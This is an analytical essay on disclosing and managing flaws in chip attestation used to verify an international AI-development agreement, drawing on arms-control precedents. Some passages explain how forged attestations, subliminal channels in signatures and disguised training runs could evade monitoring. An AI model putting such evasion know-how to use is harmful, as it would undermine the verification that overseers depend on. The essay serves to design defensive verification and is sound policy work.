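A and B could instead create an independent body to receive reports about attestation hardware and decide when to tell each state. This body could be small if it dealt with nothing else, since researchers have published only about three attacks a year on attestation hardware since 2024. Manion doubted that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every case involving many companies, but that coordinator would receive far more reports, since the main American database listed 14,650 new flaws in 2017.

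Finding one that both states trust would be harder. Manion suggested three alternatives to a single coordinator:

- a more formal version of the loose network in which CERT/CC shares information with counterparts in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands
- a group of national response teams that accept common rules on embargoes and sharing
- non-governmental organisations or companies that are sufficiently independent of any one government

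CERT/CC would not be neutral between the United States and China, because it belongs to a research centre sponsored by the US Department of Defense. Its three counterparts have ties to governments allied with Washington. National response teams could include China's CNCERT/CC, but it passes information about flaws to partners that include an office of the Ministry of State Security. That leaves the third alternative, or a joint body with staff from both states.

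Later work deals more with procedure than with trust. FIRST recommends that coordinators sharing a case choose one to lead, because confusion among them is one cause of premature publication. CERT/CC has since designed Vultron, a protocol for disclosures involving many parties. A and B could adopt such a protocol, but they would still have to agree on who runs it.

They would also have to decide how much the companies may say to one another. Microsoft's reply to Congress, quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's slides *FIRST* (2018), describes two arrangements. In a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, whoever owns the problem talks to each company separately. In a "shared bus", the companies talk directly through group calls and private mailing lists, which Microsoft thought a case like Meltdown could require. Without a shared bus, companies can produce competing patches, as the Linux companies did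 when they wrote three different sets. But when one manufacturer can write the whole repair, a hub should be enough, and it keeps the details among fewer people.

The body might lack the skill to assess a flaw. A staff of 20 would equal 10 to 20 percent of the estimated 100 to 200 hardware security researchers in the United States. The body could borrow experts for each case, but each would be one more person who knew about the flaw and had another employer.

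The neutral body would also be an obvious target for spies. If it learns of three flaws a year and each takes 223 days to repair, it holds about two unrepaired flaws at any time. A state that broke in could use both until the repairs were ready, while the other state kept trusting the attestation reports because a neutral body was handling the flaws. Keeping the technical details out of the body's files would reduce this danger, if the body could do its job without them.

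### Everyone at once

Few researchers publish a flaw in full without first giving the maker a chance to repair it. FIRST cites an online survey of about 400 researchers in which 4 per cent published this way and 92 per cent followed some form of coordinated disclosure. Those who publish immediately usually argue that attackers may already know about the flaw.

The argument has some force between A and B. If one of them had been secretly forging reports, publication would end its advantage that day. But publication would also show the other state how to forge them, and would expose every other user of the chip. Many of those users could not protect themselves quickly even if a patch existed. CERT/CC told Congress that owners can take weeks or months to install a patch after its release, and that some never do.

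Early publication is easier to defend when the vendor plans no fix. AMD planned none for TEE.fail, so its customers would have had nothing to install when an embargo ended. But if someone had warned them during the embargo, they could have moved sensitive work to other machines.

### A warning without the details

As a verifier, B needs to know that reports from a certain chip model may be false, but not how to forge one. The manufacturer could therefore send A and B the same short notice at the same time, naming the chip model and stating that its attestations are unreliable. Only the manufacturer would have the technical details.

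CERT/CC suggested something similar for operators who need a head start, and Google's Project Zero now does it in public. Under a policy that Willis (2025) announced, the team names the manufacturer and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, along with the date of the report and the deadline for full publication. The team wanted companies that depend on someone else's component to know that a repair might be coming. Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The team was still publishing such notices in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team had reported on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

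Telling both states within a week would keep any head start short, even if the manufacturer told A on the first day. In seven days, the 50,000 chips in the earlier example could do about 12 per cent of a training run of 10^26 operations. Half a million chips could finish the whole run in that time, so a week is too long for the largest clusters or for an agreement with a much lower limit. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the manufacturer has to confirm that the flaw is real before it tells two governments to stop trusting its chips.

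An agreement could also require disclosure of the date of the original report, which B would need to judge older attestations, while keeping the method secret. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld both the date and the method in December 2026.

Unlike full details, a warning also leaves the reports with some value as evidence. If A thinks there is a one in ten chance that B has worked out the method, a clean report still lowers A's suspicion from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, as in the earlier example. B should be less reassured by A's reports, because the manufacturer is in A and may have shared the details. The reports also lose value over time, as each state has longer to find the method.

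When a weakness is in the mathematics, a warning may be nearly all that anyone can usefully send. CERT/CC once had to handle a weakness affecting every machine-learning classifier trained by gradient descent, a common method, and found that no company was responsible for the problem or could fix it for everyone else. The suspected weakness in the P-256 signature curve is similar because each organisation has to replace the curve in its own systems.

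### What the warning gives away

The notice would have to reveal more than Project Zero's, which names the product but not what the flaw does to it. A and B must know that the flaw affects attestation. A laboratory in B would therefore learn which part of which chip to study, and that a method of attacking it exists.

Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, gives reasons to think a warning can greatly speed up rediscovery. His team at Google had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer resources. In March 2026 Google published evidence that the method existed but withheld the method itself. About two months later a French researcher, André Schrottenloher, published a method that needed about as many resources. Gidney thinks such secrets attract attention, and that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it.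 In a field as small as his, he writes, publicity could easily increase the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. If a warning sped up the search for a chip flaw by that much, the 8 per cent chance of rediscovery within 223 days, estimated from the 2017 studies, would become a near certainty.

Schrottenloher's case was unusually easy, though, because Google's earlier papers already contained the main idea and he needed no equipment. Someone looking for a flaw in a chip would have to run experiments, as the discoverers of BadFuse and TEE.fail did.

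The warning about cryptography on 2 December 2026 may have revealed more than was intended. Valsorda identified the 256-bit curves the same day, and also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because the NSA credited AI companies and mentioned no breakthrough in quantum hardware. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure about the curves. The NSA had recommended the same stronger alternatives in earlier guidance, so he would have expected to see them even without a new attack.

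Hurst's doubt suggests that warnings would reveal less if every notice under the agreement used the same wording and left out who had found the flaw. The manufacturer could also name several chip models when only one was flawed, but both states would then have to discount good evidence from the unaffected models.

The states might prefer to keep the warning confidential. Conflicting public statements rattled markets in December, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The owners of four bitcoin wallets, untouched since the currency's first year, moved their coins within hours of the government's warning, according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). A confidential notice would avoid such alarm and attract fewer outside researchers. But it would leave cloud customers trusting attestations that two governments knew to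 be unreliable. It also might not stay confidential for long once inspectors and data-centre staff began to act on it.

### Proving that the warning is true

With a false warning, A might persuade the manufacturer to declare B's chips unreliable, then demand intrusive inspections. Babbush and Neven (2026) similarly warned in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that unsupported claims about breaking a cryptocurrency's cryptography can themselves be an attack, because the currency's value depends on public confidence. Google therefore backed its March announcement with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique for convincing others that you have a solution without showing it to them.

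Such proofs depend on complicated software, which can have its own flaws. Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's code to forge a proof that it had achieved an even better result than Google's, as *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims stood.

For a flaw that exposes attestation keys, a simpler test might work. A and B would choose a random number together and ask the finder for a signed report that gives this number as the hash of the running software. Nobody can write a program to match a hash chosen at random, so a sound chip would never sign such a report. A valid signature would show that somebody can forge attestations, but it would not reveal how. To make collusion with the manufacturer harder, the two states could require the forgery to come from a chip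 that they had bought earlier and picked at random. This would still not satisfy B if B suspected the manufacturer of keeping copies of its chips' keys. The test also would not work for a flaw that makes a compute meter miscount but leaves the keys safe.

Both governments would also learn from the test who could forge attestations. Gidney warns that announcing a secret method shows people whom to threaten for it. The neutral body could keep the finder's name from both states by passing the random number to the finder and the signed report back. It would need much less expertise than a body that analysed flaws itself. A spy who broke in would find the names of a few researchers, which would still need protection, but no instructions for forging attestations.

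If only the chip's owner can use the flaw, a simultaneous warning with the details left to the manufacturer seems better than any of the five orders in the table. The choice is closer when the flaw also works against other people's machines, because a warning would help spies find it. A and B might then accept a few weeks of silence if a patch was nearly ready, but B would have to trust the manufacturer's estimate of how long the patch would take.

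Warnings could also be frequent. If a quarter of the roughly three attacks a year affected chips the agreement relied on, and each repair took 223 days, at least one warning would be in force more than a third of the time.

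## How could an agreement keep working while a flaw is still secret?

If warnings were in force more than a third of the time, A and B would need an agreement that still worked when neither could trust the chips' reports. Arms-control engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they designed electronic monitors that one superpower would host and the other would have to trust.

### The hidden channel in a missile count

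In 1978 the United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the Soviets would have accepted reports from the silos only with digital signatures that they could verify and the Americans could not forge. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), which relies on Simmons's account, describes a sealed unit for each silo, with sensors to detect a missile and a Soviet-built cryptographic module to authenticate the report. Trucks would keep moving missiles and dummy loads between silos so that a surprise attack could not target the real missiles.

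Experts had already approved the scheme when it reached Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory helping to design the hardware. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer there, realised that the Soviet module could reveal where the missiles were by hiding a message in its answers.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the simplest version. The host country holds a decryption key, which it uses to check that each outgoing message contains only the agreed answer. Suppose the module secretly has two encryption keys, and messages encrypted with either one decrypt to the same answer, so the host finds nothing wrong. The receiver, who knows both keys, can tell which one the module used and reads the choice as a 0 or a 1. Ten such bits would be enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

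The NSA thought Simmons was right in theory but that the channel would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the scheme, which Simmons attributed to its cost, not the flaw. Some of the background is uncertain. A ScienceBlogs writer could not work out how the original attack operated, and a reader doubted the story's premise about how the SALT II treaty limited Minuteman missiles.

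Simmons found the channel before anybody had installed the equipment, and he worked for the country it would have harmed. A Soviet designer who found it first would have had good reason to say nothing.

Attestation could have the same weakness. Simmons showed how to hide a message in a signature scheme that Taher ElGamal had recently proposed. The signer has a secret key *u* and picks a new random number *r* for each message *m*. The signature consists of a number *x*, calculated from *r*, and a number *y* that satisfies

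*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1),

where *p* is a large prime. Anyone who knows *u* can solve this equation for *r*. A dishonest signer can therefore use a secret message as *r*, and the signature will still pass every check.

The elliptic-curve signatures that Intel's and NVIDIA's chips use for attestation belong to the same family. If the manufacturer in A kept copies of the keys in B's chips, it could design the chips to hide information in the reports B sends to A. According to Simmons, a signature could conceal a couple of hundred bits by 1998. That is enough for a 128-bit encryption key, though leaking a one-terabyte AI model this way would take tens of billions of signatures. Cryptographers have since designed authentication methods that leave almost no room for hidden messages, and an agreement could require one of these methods.

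### How test-ban monitors manage their keys

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna monitors for nuclear explosions through a network of 321 stations, according to LBNL's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects*. Many of the stations are in countries that have reason to distrust one another. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes how a monitoring organisation of this kind set up its signing keys. The paper doesn't name the organisation, but it is probably the CTBTO, since Crawford had been the security chief of its data centre, according to RSA Conference's *Scott Crawford*.

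A team at each station generates a signing key pair and sends the public key to a central office. A minimum number of officials there must approve it before the office issues a certificate, and nobody may work alone on a critical part of the system. The designers had considered threshold cryptography, in which several parties each hold part of a key and must work together to sign. But no practical version existed for the signature standard that many member states preferred. Researchers had also shown that in some threshold systems a small group could forge a signature without the others' knowledge.

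If a station signs with a key that officials have not approved, the data centre suspends that station's data until somebody visits and restores the station to a trusted state. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) reports that the data centre does not use data with failed signatures to detect events. Analysts also compare each station's signals with the rest of the network, so a forged earthquake would have to appear in other stations' recordings too.

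An AI agreement could adopt the rule on suspending data, but other parts of the system would be harder to copy. A training run in one data centre leaves no trace in the next one. Crawford and Chadwick describe a method for routine key changes in which the old key authenticates the new one, but it is useless if a thief may hold the old key. Checking each replacement key in person would also take too long. At ten minutes a chip, one team working a 40-hour week would need four years to approve keys for 50,000 chips, so officials would have to approve keys in batches and inspect a sample.

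Users who understood the system disliked the work it involved, and those who didn't tended to think the work excessive, even though there were only a few hundred stations. The CTBTO still has to teach the procedure, and in April 2026 it ran a three-day course on generating keys and installing certificates, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*.

### Raising doubts about equipment

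Arms treaties also gave governments a place to raise doubts. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed compliance in the Standing Consultative Commission. They kept its proceedings private, so outsiders know little about how it handled doubts about particular equipment. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes such procedures more generally as ways to deal with ambiguities and disputes.

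Cold War treaties also protected each side's monitoring technology, such as satellites, from interference. As SIPRI points out, this protection did not cover technology the other party refused to recognise as legitimate. A and B could avoid a dispute over legitimacy by listing in advance which sensors and inspections either may use when attestations fail. They would also need those rights to be in force. The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspections of suspicious events, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that the treaty is not on track to enter into force, so the monitors can detect an event but cannot send inspectors.

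Proposals for AI agreements mostly concern ways to check compliance. Baker and colleagues' summary highlights research tasks that include having outsiders attack the verification hardware, but not deciding who should be told about the flaws those outsiders find. The paper also leaves open which organisations should run the checks. Drafters would probably have to work out most of the disclosure rules themselves.

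### A duty to notify

An agreement could require the manufacturer to warn both states at the same time, without technical details, within seven days of receiving a report of a flaw. If the manufacturer had not confirmed the flaw by then, it would send a provisional warning. Counting the seven days from receipt of the report would prevent the manufacturer from delaying the warning by investigating slowly.

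The duty would need to be narrow. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counts 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the security technologies behind Intel's and AMD's attestation. If every one led to a warning, the states would get more than one a week. The duty could instead cover only flaws that let a chip's owner sign a false report or make a compute meter miscount. The manufacturer would still have to judge which flaws met that test, and it might prefer to call an embarrassing one minor.

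The same duty could apply to flaws that the states' own agencies find, but it would be very hard to enforce. If a state hiding a flaw had a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the gain to deter it. Nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues, and a state hiding a flaw would most likely be caught through a spy, a defector or a leak. A company is easier to hold to the duty because it has many employees, keeps records and wants to go on selling chips.

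### A joint commission

Somebody has to receive the warnings, arrange the extra checks and decide when reports count again. A commission with staff from both states could do this. It might let either state suspend reports from a chip model but require both to agree before restoring them.

That rule would protect a suspicious state, but B could refuse to restore A's reports so that its inspectors could stay in A's data centres. The extra inspections could therefore end after 60 days unless the state that wants them produces new evidence of a problem. The agreement could not oblige B to believe A's reports. Crawford and Chadwick's organisation likewise vouches for where the data came from and leaves each government to decide what the data show.

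The commission would also be a target. Sandia's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) raised concern that the test-ban data centre might be a single point of failure. Each state could keep a complete copy of the commission's records so that neither would lose its evidence if somebody broke into the central office or shut it down.

### Sealed statements

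A cryptographic commitment could help the states establish afterwards who knew about a flaw, and when. A party writes down what it knows, adds a long random number, and computes a hash of the two together. It gives the hash to the other parties, who record the date. They cannot work out the text from the hash, even by testing guesses, because they do not know the random number. Later the party reveals the text and the number, and anybody can recompute the hash to check that neither has changed.

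The method needs no digital signature if both states keep dated copies, so a weakness in P-256 would not let either of them backdate a statement.

If a state deposited the hash of a statement only when it found a flaw, the deposit would alert its rival. Every state could instead deposit exactly one hash a week, whether or not it had anything to report. Each statement would follow a fixed format, and a state opening one would have to reveal the whole text. Without these rules, a state could seal two contradictory statements and open the more convenient one. A state might have to wait before opening an old statement, because the text could mention other flaws that nobody had yet repaired.

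A commitment shows that somebody knew of a flaw by a certain date, but they may have known earlier. If B finds a flaw and seals a statement that it has found none, the hash fixes that statement in place but doesn't reveal that it is false. If a stolen file or a defector later contradicted the statement, A could point to a specific breach. A state that refuses to deposit anything has broken a rule, but the refusal doesn't reveal what the state knows.

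Sealed statements would probably be most useful to honest parties. The manufacturer could seal the original report of the flaw and a list of everyone it had told, like the list the Linux developers ask for. The finder could seal the technical details when the warning went out and open them after the repair to show that the warning had been accurate.

The states could also deposit hashes of the attestation reports as the chips produce them. Then somebody who copied a key in June could not forge a report from March. But there is no settled rule for how much weight to give reports that a prover signed before anyone is known to have found the flaw.

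### Checks to use during the repair

While the reports are suspended, other evidence has to replace them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more physical access, such as data centre inspections, can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet available. Baker and colleagues describe most of the possible substitutes.

| Check | What it could show | What it needs in advance | Main weakness |
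|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and chip counts | Whether the chips are where their owner says | A register of chips, with markings that are hard to fake | Gives little idea of what the chips are computing |
| Power sensors | Whether the chips work harder than the declared tasks require | Sensors and good estimates of each task's power use | Smaller violations fall within the margin of error |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Installed taps, and either unencrypted data or the decryption keys | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
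| Re-running samples of work | Whether the declared work gives the declared results | A small cluster that both states can secure | A cheat may be able to fake work that passes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff know of a violation | Agreed limits on questions, and protection for staff | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |

Counting chips is the easiest of these to start quickly. If 1 per cent of a state's 50,000 declared chips were missing, inspectors who asked to see 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the missing chips. They would have to identify the chips by physical markings, because the flaw might let one chip report another's identity.

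Sensors and taps take much longer to install, so the states would need to have them in place before any flaw appeared. Monitoring every chip precisely could require millions of devices, but Baker and colleagues suggest that one per server rack might be enough if the states accept a larger margin of error. One design they discuss, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEGs), intercepts the data passing between chips. States could fit some kinds of tap to existing chips, and the taps' designers could put security ahead of speed, which makers of AI chips rarely do.

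The cluster used to re-run work would also need chips without the flaw. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could perhaps manufacture a small amount of repaired hardware for it, at much lower cost than replacing all of the prover's hardware. With a working cluster, the states could check samples of declared work while most of their chips were still waiting for repairs.

Replacement devices also have keys to protect. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes arms-control sensors that number every message, so that missing messages can be noticed, and destroy their signing key if they detect tampering. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) looked for tampering with monitoring equipment in host countries through differential fuzz testing, which sends many unusual inputs to two versions of a device and compares their responses. But if the sensors used the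 same signature method as the AI chips, one mathematical weakness could undermine both.

Every check also gives the other state a chance to learn secrets. Escorts can accompany inspectors, as they did in nuclear arms control. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes the Red Box, a device that would let the host review sensor data and remove sensitive parts while the monitoring party could still trust that the rest was authentic. Even so, an inspector in a leading AI data centre would learn something from its layout and equipment.

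Inspections triggered by a warning could discourage states from reporting flaws. If a warning about B's chips led to A's inspectors entering B's best data centres, B's agencies would have one more reason to keep a discovery secret. The same inspections should therefore apply to both states, whoever found the flaw. Holding a few inspections every month anyway might also help, because a warning would then change less.

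### Repairing both states' chips together

The manufacturer could send new firmware to the declared data centres in both states at the same hour. The agreement would set a date on which both states' verifiers stopped accepting the old keys. If the verifiers waited for the slower state to finish updating, that state could delay to keep forging reports.

Even if both states receive the fix at the same time, one may take longer to install it because it owns more of the affected chips or has older servers that need more testing. The manufacturer also has to issue a certificate for every new key, and a manufacturer in A could deal with A's requests first. The commission could require it to issue certificates to the two states in equal proportions each day. Chips that missed the deadline would have to be switched off or remain under the replacement checks.

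Installing new firmware does not permanently fix the flaw if the owner can reinstall the old version. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) discusses a "ratchet", a stored version number that an owner can raise but not lower. Until the owner raises it, the chip will run any signed release with a version number above the stored one, so one faulty release could remain exploitable indefinitely. The paper recommends using attestation to check that the number has changed. If the flaw allows attestations to be forged, this check and re-provisioning both depend on a deeper secret that the owner has not copied.

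If the owner has copied that secret too, the remedy depends on how the chip stores it. *T-Edge* (2024), which concerns smaller computing devices, explains that nobody can replace a secret in permanent fuses unless the designer left spare fuses. A secret in battery-backed memory can be replaced, sometimes remotely. An agreement could require chips in declared data centres to have spare fuses or replaceable secrets, which might save the states from buying millions of new chips. But whoever installs the new secret could keep a copy, so B would want its own people to watch.

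### Two roots of trust

Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes how two parties who each expect the other to cheat can trust the same monitoring data. The method links two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can forge a message without detection unless all the parties conspire. The parties can also convince an outside arbiter that the data are genuine.

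For AI chips, A's manufacturer could supply one signing device and a company in B another, and each report would need both signatures. A flaw in the first device would no longer be enough to forge a report, and B would not have to trust a company subject to A's laws.

The benefit of a second device depends on whether the two fail separately. If a warning would be in force 37 per cent of the time with one device, warnings would be in force for both at once about 14 per cent of the time with two equally fragile, independent devices. If half of the flaws affected both devices, the figure would be about 24 per cent. Shared flaws are a realistic danger, since the memory-encryption weakness of 2025 affected both Intel and AMD. The devices should at least use different mathematics, because a signature scheme can be broken quickly. The mathematician John Pollard broke one of the two schemes in Simmons's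 1985 paper within a week of the conference where it was presented.

Simmons's solution also assumes that the sensors measure correctly and that the only danger is someone altering or forging the data afterwards. If a compute meter were faulty, both signatures on its total would be genuine, but the total would still be wrong. The second root would therefore need its own measurements, perhaps from a network tap or power sensor that both states had examined.

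This protection has drawbacks. A fault in either device would make an honest report unusable, and B could suspend A's reports by making its own device fail. A would also have to check B's electronics for hidden channels, because they would sit inside A's data centres, as Soviet modules would have sat in American silos.

### An invented incident, day by day

Suppose A and B have adopted these provisions, except the second root of trust. Each has 50,000 chips of the same model. Researchers at a Belgian university discover that a chip's owner can copy the attestation key, and they report this to the manufacturer in A. The dates below are invented, but the interval before publication matches Foreshadow's.

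| Day | What happens | Standing of the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The manufacturer receives the university's report and deposits a hash of it | Both states still rely on them |
| 6 | The manufacturer confirms the flaw | Both states still rely on them |
| 7 | The manufacturer warns both states at the same hour, and the university proves the flaw with a test forgery | Both states suspend them |
| 8 | Both states stop moving chips between sites and compare recent power records | Suspended |
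| 14 | Inspectors in each state ask to see 300 chips at random | Suspended |
| 60 | The manufacturer briefs the server makers who will help to distribute the repair | Suspended |
| 150 | Both states receive the new firmware at the same hour | Suspended |
| 180 | Verifiers reject all the old keys | Reports from repaired chips count again |
| 195 | The commission finishes checking a sample of the new keys | Unrepaired chips stay off or under the other checks |
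| 223 | The university and the manufacturer publish, and all parties open their sealed statements | Each state decides how far to trust the older reports |

For the first week, A and B rely on reports that an owner could forge, and A may hear of the flaw before B does. From day 7 to day 14, the states depend on power records and whatever their spies can see. B's government probably learns the details from its server makers soon after day 60. By then both states have stopped believing the reports, so knowing how to forge them no longer helps either one cheat.

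In a worse version, B found the flaw 100 days before the university did and had been forging reports ever since. The warning ends the deception, but B keeps any model it has trained. B's sealed statements for those 14 weeks say that it knew of no flaw, so opening them on day 223 reveals nothing. The chip count on day 14 shows every chip in place.

A's best chance of discovering the forgery is to examine sensor readings from those 14 weeks. Baker and colleagues list three signs of hidden computing: declared work that seems unnecessarily slow, chips that draw more power than the declared work needs, and physical readings that do not match that work. B might have disguised the training well enough to avoid all three. A can check for these signs only if the sensors were already running, and someone was keeping the readings, before anyone knew of a flaw.
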